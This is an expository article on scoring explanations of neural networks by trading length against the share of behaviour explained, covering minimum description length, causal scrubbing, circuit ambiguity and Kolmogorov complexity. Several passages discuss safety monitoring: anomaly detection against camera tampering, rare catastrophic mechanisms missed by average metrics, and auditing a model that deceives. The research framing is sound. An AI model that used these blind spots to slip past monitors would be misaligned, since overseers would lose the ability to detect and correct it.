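# Simplicity Penalties for Explanations of Neural Networks: Trading Length Against the Share of Behaviour Explained

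## What an explanation of a neural network covers and what it leaves out

A simplicity penalty is a scoring rule that takes points off an explanation of a neural network for being long. Such an explanation is an account of how the network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose working depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Instead of people writing the weights by hand, a training procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs on a large body of examples are good. The resulting program works, but its makers cannot read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers can inspect every weight, compute the output for any input and repeat any experiment exactly, yet still do not understand the system. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to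 supply that understanding.

An explanation of a neural network can be too short or too long. A short one may cover nearly everything the network does and still miss something rare. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, an explanation that omits this is still right about all the other inputs, and a million random tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A complete explanation may be as long as the network itself, and then it is no easier to read than the weights. A simplicity penalty sets how much coverage to give up for a shorter explanation.

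### The terms

A *behaviour* is a measurable property of a model's outputs over a stated distribution of inputs. One example is a language model's average loss (the error score that training reduces) on encyclopedia articles. Honesty counts as a behaviour only once someone specifies how to measure it and on which inputs.

A *mechanistic explanation* accounts for a model's behaviour in terms of its weights and internal computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to use such explanations to predict and check what models do, gives the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and it usually predicts a diamond. One explanation is that training pushed the model to match reality, where diamonds stay where they are. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets this explanation aside as "teleological" and calls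 for one that starts from the weights and the inputs alone. Two models that make the same predictions can then need different explanations. One might represent the diamond as a basic object with stable properties, while another might simulate light bouncing off atoms, in which case the diamond stays put as a distant consequence of the physics.

An explanation should match how a network computes its outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal activations. For example, an explanation that says a network adds numbers column by column, carrying digits, may predict every sum correctly but be false because the network adds in some other way.

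The *fraction explained* is how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, relative to a baseline that explains nothing. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10 and the network reaches 2. If a stripped-down network that keeps only what the explanation includes reaches 4, the explanation recovers 6 of the 8 points, or 0.75. For a long time, few people computed such a measure. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue that all mechanistic work must assess how well an interpretation explains the phenomenon, and that little research had addressed this question.

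*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write an explanation down in a chosen language. In a language that already has a number for each of 1,024 neurons, pointing to one of them takes 10 bits. A language without those numbers would need more. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity an open question for interpretability. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the reader, because an explanation's complexity depends on what the person interpreting it already has available.

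A *complexity penalty* is a term in the score of an explanation that lowers the score as description length grows. In its simplest form,

score = F − λL,

where F is the fraction explained, L is the description length in bits, and λ is the price of length, the amount of fraction explained that one more bit has to buy. Take an explanation of 200 bits that explains 0.90 of a behaviour and a rival of 500 bits that explains 0.95. At λ = 0.0001 the scores are 0.88 and 0.90, and the longer explanation wins. Double the price and they become 0.86 and 0.85, and the shorter one wins. Nothing about the network has changed between the two verdicts. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), which is about the mental models people form, puts a weight of the same sort on a model's length and allows that different contexts may call for different values.

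An explanation is *strongly scoped* if it covers a behaviour only when the mechanisms at work in the reference data produce it. Suppose a language model writes that a character in a story screams, and in all the reference stories it does so because it represents the character as frightened. A strongly scoped explanation would cover those screams but not a scream that the model writes because it represents the character as excited. The phrase appears in *MAD Agenda*, a set of personal research notes, with the gloss "to explain one mechanism but not others". To get such explanations, the notes say, "You add a complexity penalty." The penalty is meant to remove whatever isn't needed to explain the behaviour in the reference data. The notes leave open how well this works in theory and where the trade-off between a simple description and a good one should fall.

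### Two explanations nobody wants

The shortest possible explanation is the empty one. It has no length and explains nothing, so F and L are both zero.

The opposite extreme is a lookup table that lists the network's output for every input. If the only requirement is to match the network's outputs, the table explains everything. A table for a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs needs only 256 rows, but one for ten-word prompts drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words needs about 10<sup>47</sup>. A copy of the network's weights is a much shorter complete account, but it is no more enlightening. The table also contains nothing about the inside of the network, so by the standard of explanatory faithfulness it explains no mechanism.

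The same trade-off appears in proofs about networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on an algorithmic task and then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The brute-force proof checks every possible input, which gives the tightest bound but makes the proof very long. The trivial proof states that the network is at least 0% accurate, which is true of any network. Other proofs fall between these two and use structure in the weights to get a tighter bound than a proof of the same length could without it. ARC takes this as a clear demonstration that shorter proofs better explain why the network is accurate.

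A lookup table can still be a good explanation, because some of what a network does is memorization. If a model has stored the capitals of a hundred countries, and no rule connects a country's name to its capital, then a list of a hundred pairs may be the best explanation. ARC accepts a table when no other explanation does better on the combined total of length and behaviour left unexplained. A researcher cannot tell from length alone whether a long explanation has missed a pattern or there is no pattern to find.

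### The two-part message

Statisticians have a standard way of weighing a short account against a complete one. It is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, state it in a sentence: the best explanation of a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of that data. In Rissanen's original version the description has two parts, first a hypothesis and then the data as encoded with the hypothesis's help. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the quantity to minimise as

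L(H) + L(D|H),

in which the first term is the cost, in bits, of stating the hypothesis H, and the second is the cost of sending the data D to a receiver who already has H.

Three of his examples, each a sequence of 10,000 bits, show how this works. The first repeats 0001 from start to finish. A one-line program prints it, so a tiny hypothesis describes the whole sequence and leaves the second part of the message empty. The second comes from tossing a fair coin. With overwhelming probability no hypothesis helps, and the shortest message is about as long as the sequence. The third is also random, but has roughly four times as many 0s as 1s. A sender can first state how many 1s there are, which takes about 14 bits, and then use a code that favours 0s, which encodes the rest in about 7,200 bits. This saves more than a quarter of the message, but the second part must still give the exact positions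 of the 1s.

The sender's message is 10,000 bits long at both extremes. All the bits are in the second part if the hypothesis is empty, and in the first part if the hypothesis is the entire sequence. A hypothesis is useful only if it makes the total shorter.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe Alice sending Bob a list of labels for inputs he already has. She sends the settings of a model, then whatever Bob needs to get from the model's predictions to the true labels. The paper calls the number of bits needed to describe the settings a complexity penalty, because settings that take more bits to describe must save more bits on the labels if Alice is to choose them. The same setup applies to explanations if the labels are a network's own outputs and Alice sends an explanation of the network in place of the settings. She then sends corrections,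 and their length measures what the explanation left out.

The principle does not fit explanations of neural networks perfectly. In the two-part message, the hypothesis and the data are both measured in bits, so each bit of hypothesis has to save at least one bit of data, and no weight is needed to compare them. A fraction explained is not in bits, which is why the score F − λL needs a λ. (ARC's surprise accounting keeps both halves in bits.) The principle also doesn't require the hypothesis to match how the network computes the labels, as long as it gives Bob the labels in a short message. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a compressed zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original.

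Much of the case for penalising complexity in statistics comes from noisy data. Grünwald illustrates this with a scatter of points. A straight line misses the pattern, while for any n points some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them. That curve typically does badly on new points from the same source because it has followed random fluctuations. A cubic that misses most of the points slightly predicts better, and what it leaves out is mostly noise. A trained network, by contrast, is a fixed function. An explanation can still overfit the sample of inputs a researcher used, so some of the statistical argument still applies. But when a short explanation fails to account for an output, something in the weights still produced that output. The unexplained part may be a harmless quirk, but it may also be what the researcher was looking for, so leaving it out bears on safety.

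### What the explanation is for

Whether an omission matters depends on the use. Two uses in AI safety make opposite demands.

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in samples. ARC hopes to infer such rates from the algorithm the model has learned, without having to observe a catastrophe first. If an explanation of that algorithm omits a rare mechanism that causes catastrophes, the estimate will be too low.

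Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output if a different mechanism from the normal one produced it. For example, cameras might show a diamond because a robber has tampered with the cameras. The explanation of normal behaviour has to leave out this tampering, because otherwise the faked picture would count as normal.

A single explanation, taken as a whole, cannot do both jobs. Choosing the training data carefully does not solve the problem for anomaly detection either. ARC points out that even if no training example involves tampering, tampering may still have had some probability of occurring in training, and then the best explanation of why the diamond appears on camera would include it. Pushing for completeness therefore brings tampering into the explanation. A length penalty may remove it, but the penalty weighs the bits needed to describe a mechanism against how much behaviour it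 explains, regardless of whether the mechanism is dangerous.

To find out what a simplicity penalty does in practice, a researcher has to measure how much of the network's behaviour an explanation covers and how long the explanation is, then combine the two numbers into a score. The researcher then has to test the penalty on behaviour that is rare and bad.

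## Measuring how much of the behaviour is explained

An explanation of a network is a set of claims about its internals, so researchers cannot run it on an input and measure its loss. Instead, they test it by editing the network. They keep the internal values that the explanation relies on, scramble the rest, and check whether the network still behaves as before.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a systematic way of doing the scrambling. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it in 2022. *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a small network that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that an internal value A records whether the first number is above 3, B records whether the second is, and D, computed from A and B, records whether at least one of the two numbers is. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another internal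 value, C, make no difference.

The test starts from a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. The output depends on D, so the algorithm takes D's value from another input that should give the same D, which here means any input whose first or second number is above 3. D in turn depends on A and B, and the algorithm draws a fresh input for each. If A records only whether the first number is above 3, its value on (8, 0, 4) can replace its value on (5, 6, 7). Values that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, such as C, come from an input chosen at random.

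The network then computes its output from this patchwork, and the researcher scores the output against the correct answer for the reference input. The researcher repeats this many times and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the average stays close to the network's own loss. If the network was using information that the hypothesis leaves out, the swaps destroy that information and the loss usually goes up.

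Many earlier studies set the supposedly irrelevant values to zero instead. Redwood Research objects that this tests a different claim, because deleting a component can disrupt a network even if the component holds no information about the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example. Yavuz gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and picked out twelve neurons. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about a particular country. A researcher who relied on zeroing might include these neurons in an explanation of how the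 model answers that Paris is the capital of France.

Causal scrubbing can still pass a false hypothesis. If every text in the dataset that mentions a king also mentions a crown, a researcher can mistake a king detector for a crown detector, and scrubbing will not change the loss. The method also takes its swaps from the dataset, so it cannot test a claim about inputs with some property if only one input in the dataset has that property.

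### The percentage of loss recovered

With average loss as the behaviour, the fraction explained becomes the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L<sub>baseline</sub> − L<sub>explanation</sub>) / (L<sub>baseline</sub> − L<sub>model</sub>) × 100%

In causal scrubbing, L<sub>explanation</sub> is the loss after the swaps.

One of the first results concerned induction heads, which are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Dursley" has appeared in a text, they help the model complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested the standard account of how they work, using a two-layer model and text on which induction was likely to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text.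 The account therefore had to explain the 0.053 increase.

The standard account of induction heads recovered 35% of the behaviour. It makes one claim about each of the three kinds of information an induction head uses, and when tested separately, these claims recovered 90%, 79% and 51%. The team then loosened the account, for instance by letting the heads compare the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one, and recovered 76%. Leaving several first-layer heads entirely unscrambled raised this to 91%, but that version made fewer claims about what those heads do. The team's next account was more specific. It recovered less, 86%, but described more of the mechanism.

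The same post warns that the percentage is "not actually a fraction", because it can be negative or exceed 100%. It is negative if the swaps leave the network doing worse than the baseline. It exceeds 100% if the explanation omits something that was hurting the network's performance. For example, a network may have a rule of thumb and a mechanism that suppresses the rule where it does not apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the mechanism only hurts performance, so an explanation that leaves it out scores higher than a complete one.

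Other measures of coverage have the same problem. *Faithfulness* compares how strongly part of the network favours the right answer with how strongly the whole network does, and a score of 1 means the two are equal. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one set of components and 0.07 for another.

The share explained also depends on the baseline. In another early test, the Redwood team studied a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their baseline was the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the strings, which came to 4.30, while the network's own loss was close to zero. Their most detailed hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, so it recovered 72%. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being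 balanced would have a loss of 0.57, which recovers 87% on the same scale. The shuffled baseline is so poor because the network is very confident, and shuffling makes many of its confident answers wrong, which greatly increases the loss. The 72% therefore doesn't mean that the team understood nearly three quarters of the network, though the hypothesis may still be informative, since making the scrambled network less confident would probably cut its loss a good deal.

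A few months later, a member of the team came to much the same view, writing in a comment under the original post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The team member proposed using the percentage to search for explanations, then judging them by how useful they are for tasks such as finding inputs that fool the model or telling two of its mechanisms apart.

### What an average hides

Suppose the baseline loss is 4.0, the model's loss is 2.0 and the explanation's loss is 2.02. The explanation recovers 1.98 of the 2.0 gap between baseline and model, or 99%. Suppose also that on one input in a million the model does something the explanation leaves out, and that this changes the loss on that input by 10, five times the model's average loss. The average loss over all inputs changes by 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001, which is 0.0005% of the gap. The score is therefore about 99% whether or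 not the explanation includes the rare behaviour, and even a small penalty on length could outweigh the benefit of describing it. The unexplained 1% is 0.02 of loss, which is what 2,000 separate omissions of this size would add up to.

Averaging the loss can hide even common errors if they cancel. Suppose the model's losses on four inputs are 1, 3, 1 and 3, and the explanation's are 3, 1, 3 and 1. Both average 2.0, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss while being wrong about every input. *Interpretability As A Science* gives a two-input example in which an edit to the model lowers one loss by 3.3 and raises the other by 3.3. It proposes squaring the differences before adding them.

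Variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the explanation's average squared error to the variance of the quantity being predicted. In the four-input example, each error is 2, so the average squared error is 4. The variance of the model's losses is 1, so the variance explained is −3, or −300%. The third option is to count how often the explanation and the model agree on an input to within some tolerance, say 0.5. In the example they never agree, because every error is 2.

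| Measure | Four inputs, errors cancel | One input in a million missed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 100% | moves by 0.0005 percentage points |
| Variance explained | −300% | falls by 0.0025 percentage points, if the variance is 4 |
| Agreement input by input | 0 of 4 | 999,999 of 1,000,000 |

Cancelling errors also occur in practice. In a commonly studied task called indirect object identification, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A well-known explanation identifies a small set of components that perform this task in the language model GPT-2. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that these components match the full model on average but not on many individual prompts, because scores far above 100% on some prompts offset scores below zero on others. The paper recommends reporting the worst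 case along with the average.

The Redwood team preferred averages because some of what a network does on a particular input is noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to account for that noise. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, has a definite output for each input. Requiring agreement on every input therefore makes explanations longer, often to cover details that nobody cares about. In safety work, however, the researcher may not know in advance which details can be ignored.

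Input-by-input comparison can still miss rare behaviour, because a random test will usually not include the input where it occurs. If the test does include that input, the largest error will show the disagreement. But the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network agree is an average, so a rule that accepts any explanation covering a share 1 − ε of inputs will accept one that omits the rare behaviour if ε is a millionth or more. The researcher needs both the worst-case error and a way to find the inputs that produce it.

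### Different subcircuits with the same score

A subcircuit is a subset of a network's components, together with some of the connections between them. Several subcircuits can agree with the full network on every input, so even complete agreement does not identify a single explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal values, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A subcircuit with only A always gives the right output, and so does one with only B. The two are equally short, so a preference for short explanations gives no reason to pick one over the other. It also rules out the correct explanation, which includes both A and B, because that one is longer and predicts the outputs no better. Intervening on the network shows that both subcircuits are incomplete. If a researcher forces A to 1, the network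 outputs 1 even when the input is 0, but the subcircuit with only B outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 shows the same error in the subcircuit with only A.

In real networks the alternatives are harder to eliminate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks and found this kind of ambiguity both in locating a circuit and in interpreting it. A series of posts from 2026 describes a sequence of tests on one such case. The researchers trained a tiny network on exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true, and checked every subcircuit. Several got all four possible input combinations right. Two of these performed equally well even on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the normal range.

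The researchers then changed values inside the network, as described in *poking and editing the circuits*. When they moderately changed neurons that a subcircuit shared with the full network, one of the two subcircuits matched the full network slightly better. Extreme changes to neurons outside the subcircuits made both fail, although under either explanation those neurons should not have mattered. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the researchers swapped values between inputs, much as in causal scrubbing, and this identified a single set of neurons. However, that set had several versions with different connections, which all scored the same.

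Language models show the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subcircuits that could identify the indirect object with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subcircuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and both were 100% accurate. They shared 96 connections, 4.1% of those that appeared in either.

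The search already penalised size, so this is direct evidence that a simplicity penalty can fail to produce a single answer. The subcircuits also varied without the penalty on reuse. When Chen and colleagues removed that penalty and ran the search 20 times from different random starting points, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one subcircuit, but only 20 connections appeared in all 20 subcircuits.

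The experiment may exaggerate the ambiguity for two reasons. First, it counted a subcircuit as correct whenever it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if its probabilities were far from GPT-2's. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of narrow target with a requirement to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The smallest overlap between two subcircuits was 6% under the narrow target and 34% under the broad one, so a more demanding definition of the behaviour narrows the choice of subcircuits but still leaves more than one. Second, the experiment zeroed everything outside the subcircuit, and a subcircuit that can do the task alone may not be what the whole network relies on.

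Researchers disagree about whether subcircuits with different connections are different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should then produce D. They varied only how common the words were, and ran each extraction three times. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their tests can detect distinct mechanisms, since they correctly did so in small models trained to use two separate rules. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and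 finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable in function.

Yavuz looked for alternatives within a single explanation. He asked small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. He then replaced the values of twelve neurons with their values from the first-step question alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This made the models prefer Simba to Scar. The same replacement shifted the answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

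Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to shift the answer in one model, while the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each shift the answer. This was more common when the model was initially unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the data. The full group of twelve was therefore a longer explanation than necessary in most cases, and there was often more than one way to shorten it.

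### How much current explanations cover

The 2026 figures for language models look high. For nine tasks, Chen and colleagues found subcircuits of GPT-2 that contained between 1% and just over 3% of its connections and averaged between 94% and nearly 100% accuracy. On the indirect-object task, three connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy.

These are accuracies on narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much of a model's loss on ordinary text can be explained. Guessing between two names already gives 50%. A subcircuit that gives "Mary" a probability barely above that of "John" is counted as fully correct, even if the model itself is nearly certain. The figures also depend on which parts of the network the researcher leaves active during the test. Researchers commonly keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou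 and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Accuracy measured this way partly reflects connections that the explanation leaves out, so the explanation's stated length is too short.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, concluded in a later comment on the work that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size. He thought few researchers used the method partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. High accuracy on copying or on identifying indirect objects does not refute his conclusion, because a language model's loss depends on many other things it has learned.

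## Measuring the length of an explanation

Circuit studies usually report size as a number of neurons or connections, but a researcher who wants to subtract length from coverage needs the length in bits. An explanation must also state what the neurons do, as well as list them, and the number of bits this description takes depends on the language it is written in.

### The choice of language

Suppose a network adds hours on a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2, by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. Explaining this in terms of angles takes 300 bits in a language with built-in sines and cosines. In a language with only addition and multiplication, the explanation must first define those functions, and it takes 800 bits. A list of rules of thumb takes 400 bits in either language. The angle explanation accounts for 0.90 of the behaviour and the rules of thumb for 0.88.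 With a penalty of 0.0001 per bit, the rules of thumb score 0.84 in both languages. The angle explanation scores higher than that in the first language, at 0.87, but lower in the second, at 0.82.

Kolmogorov complexity, which Andrey Kolmogorov proposed in 1965, is the standard attempt to define length without such accidents. It starts from a universal programming language U, meaning one that can express any computation. The complexity of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

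K<sub>U</sub>(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Grünwald's repeated 0001 therefore has a low complexity, while his fair coin tosses almost certainly have one of about 10,000 bits.

The definition still mentions a language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much the language can matter. For any two universal languages U and V there is a number c, the same for every text x, such that

|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c.

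The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that reads and runs V programs. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K<sub>U</sub>(x) is at most K<sub>V</sub>(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The constant c hardly matters for a text of a billion bits, but it can matter for explanations that people can read, because these are short and an interpreter for an everyday programming language takes many thousands of bits. If c is 10,000, the theorem allows an explanation of 300 bits in one language to take 10,300 in another. At 0.0001 per bit, the extra 10,000 bits add a penalty of 1, which equals the difference in score between explaining none of the behaviour and explaining all of it. The real gap may be much smaller, but the theorem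 does not rule out a reversal like the one in the clock example.

Someone could even design a language to favour a particular explanation. They could start with any universal language and redefine its programs so that "0" prints the favoured explanation and "1" followed by an ordinary program runs that program. The new language is also universal, but its shortest program for the favoured explanation is one bit long, and its shortest program for any other text is at most one bit longer than before. A comparison of lengths therefore means little unless the researcher chose the language before seeing the explanations.

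Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. If a program could compute it, another short program could search for the first text with a complexity above a million bits and print it. That short program would then be a description of the text far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. A researcher who writes down an explanation shows that the shortest one is no longer than that, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

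### Competing definitions of simplicity

Two research teams studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and arrived at explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. *Evaluating Explanations* uses this case to introduce the problem of choosing between rival explanations. It proposes a list of "explanatory virtues" from four schools in the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, such as accuracy on data already seen, success on new data, the ability to account for many observations together, openness to refutation, and use of general laws. Simplicity is also on the list, with three definitions that can rank explanations differently.

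| Measure | What it counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The entities an explanation refers to | One neuron and one huge module each count as a single entity |
| Conciseness | Bits needed to write the explanation, given some background theory | The count changes with the background theory |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Bits in the shortest program that generates the explanation | Nobody can compute it in general |

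The difference between the first two measures matters for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal values as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Their usual simplicity measure is the number of features active at once, a form of parsimony. A comment under *sparsify a mechanistic interpretability research agenda*, a research plan built around these tools, points out that with enough features, only one needs to be active for each input. With a billion features for a billion inputs, naming the active one takes only 30 bits, but the dictionary is little better than a lookup table. A measure that includes the bits for the dictionary does not favour such a dictionary. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, switching from a feature count to description length removed the incentive to split features needlessly and gave researchers a principled way to choose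 the dictionary's size.

Another virtue on the list depends on simplicity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit to it raises the value of

log(accuracy) − k(E),

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation E. An astronomer who adds a special rule for each planet that disobeys a theory gains some accuracy, but pays for every rule. The formula is a complexity penalty, and nobody can apply it without first choosing k. This is one reason why the framework puts a clear definition of simplicity first among its suggestions for future research. With an agreed definition, researchers could place rival explanations on a single chart of accuracy against simplicity. The framework regards compact proofs, which treat the cost of checking a proof as a measure of simplicity, as a promising start.

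### Adding up the parts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, from May 2026, offers a measure that researchers could compute at least in part. It treats a model as a diagram of boxes, which compute things, and wires, which carry values between them. A researcher may draw the boxes around neurons, layers or any other units, as long as the whole diagram still computes what the model computes. The *compositional description length* is

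L(diagram) + Σ L(box) + L(interpretation).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe how the components are connected, and the second is the number needed to describe what each component computes. Together they give the length of the decomposition. The third term is the number of bits needed to translate those computations into concepts that people understand.

The paper proves that this total is an upper bound on the minimal length of the explanation. Someone who has the wiring and all the boxes can assemble the whole computation, so the computation takes no more bits to describe than its parts and their arrangement. Someone who also has the method of interpretation can apply it to the computation to get the explanation. For Kolmogorov complexity, each step holds only up to an additive constant, which the theorem omits.

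The paper requires each box's description to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the box computes, to within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, a short but uninformative label such as "a mathematical function" could make any box look simple.

There is a worked calculation for a small classifier, but there are no experiments. The classifier takes 64 input features and gives four scores, two for kinds of animal and two for colours. Each weight adds 8 bits to the length of the explanation, and each box or wire adds 16.

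| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour paths share a stage | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The separate paths are the shortest explanation and also the easiest to understand. According to the paper, the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the direction of the inequality, but the direction can depend on those numbers too. If a box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the undivided box would be shortest at 2,288 bits, followed by the separate paths at 2,320 and the shared stage at 2,464. Eighty bits is a lot for a wire, but even this tiny example has no ranking of all three that holds in every language. Only the advantage of the separate paths over the shared stage is safe, because the separate paths need fewer weights and fewer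 boxes and wires.

The calculation also leaves out the third term. The paper assumes that separating the paths does not make the parts harder to interpret, which is reasonable here but not in general. A shorter decomposition may have parts that are harder to interpret, and it lowers the total only if it saves more bits than the extra interpretation adds.

One way to guarantee this is to choose a code in which descriptions get shorter whenever the parts get easier for people to interpret. Every shortening then passes the test. But choosing such a code requires knowing what people find easy to interpret, which nobody has measured, so the theorem reduces only part of the problem to arithmetic.

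### Simple for whom

A manual that contains the words "conjugates French verbs" is short only for a reader who knows French. A comment on *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, a blog post about guessing how AI systems work inside, defines "simple to humans" along these lines, as description length relative to what people already know.

Another comment in the discussion gives a hypothetical example. A model with 100 billion weights reaches a loss of 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and a 300 KB manual that people can understand explains how it could reach 2.5. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 200 GB, roughly 670,000 times as much as the manual. If the baseline is random guessing among 50,000 words, with a loss of 10.8 nats, the manual explains 94% of the performance. But the remaining half a nat means that the manual typically gives the correct next word only about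 61% of the probability that the model gives it.

The comment uses the example to compare how compactly people and networks can express the same skill. If people need many more bits than a network, any manual for that skill will be long, however orderly the network is. Some of a network's weights may also encode things that are hard to describe in human terms, such as thousands of weak associations between words, which make the manual even longer.

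People who have studied networks disagree about how common this is. The post advises readers that the inside of an AI system is "always weirder than you think". A commenter who had gone into biology expecting a mess replied that living systems had turned out to be much more orderly, and so had neural networks, although the order was often not what researchers had guessed. The commenter who defined "simple to humans" had not found that most of a model's weights serve anything simple, but allowed that undiscovered short explanations might exist. A failed search cannot rule such explanations out, so people's views depend largely on their prior expectations.

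### The size of a full explanation

A comment under *sparsify a mechanistic interpretability research agenda* argues that a manual explaining everything a model does could not be much shorter than the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, the manual would be about 10 terabytes, or ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books.

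A counting argument makes the estimate plausible. There are far fewer short descriptions than long texts, so fewer than one in a thousand texts of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter. A network whose weights use their full capacity would be hard to shorten for the same reason. But trained weights are not random, and engineers often store them in fewer bits with little loss of performance, so the argument gives a reason to expect a long manual without proving that a short one is impossible.

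One reply is that AI systems could write and read the manual. The commenter finds this plausible, but adds that "sparse" and "short description length" do not mean small in absolute terms. A manual that only an AI can get through may help check a model, but it does not give a person an overview.

The research plan's defender also replies that many uses do not need a full explanation. An audit for deception might need only the 0.0001% of the network that is active when the model deceives. That would be 10 megabytes of a 10-terabyte model, or about ten books. This would make the explanation far shorter, but only if the auditor can find those 10 megabytes without reading the rest of the model. Other uses might need more than 99.99% of the network.

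A deeper disagreement is about what needs explaining. The defender argues that it is the network together with its data, because different inputs trigger different computations in the same weights. A complete record of these computations for every input would be vastly larger than the network, so an explanation longer than the weights could still be a compression if it described recurring computations once and reused those descriptions for new inputs.

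One critic in the thread objected that the data is larger than the network only by a constant factor, perhaps twenty words or word pieces for each weight. The defender answered that the two sizes multiply, because each input interacts with each weight. Another critic asked what counts as a "part", when a part is "active", and how to compress the resulting list. Without answers, nobody can compare the lengths. Choosing which parts to allow means choosing a language, so this dispute has the same difficulty as the clock example.

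### Explanations longer than the model

An explanation can be longer than the thing it explains, as in the Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells, each live or dead, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are live. These rules can be written in perhaps 200 bits.

From a random start, these rules produce regularities that are not obvious from reading them. Gliders, for instance, are small patterns that travel across the grid, so activity in one place can make activity in a distant place more likely a little later. To explain this correlation, a researcher has to point out the glider. Another correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Specifying that pattern can take 250 bits, one for each cell, which is more than it takes to state the rules. Larger patterns can need longer explanations, with no upper limit.

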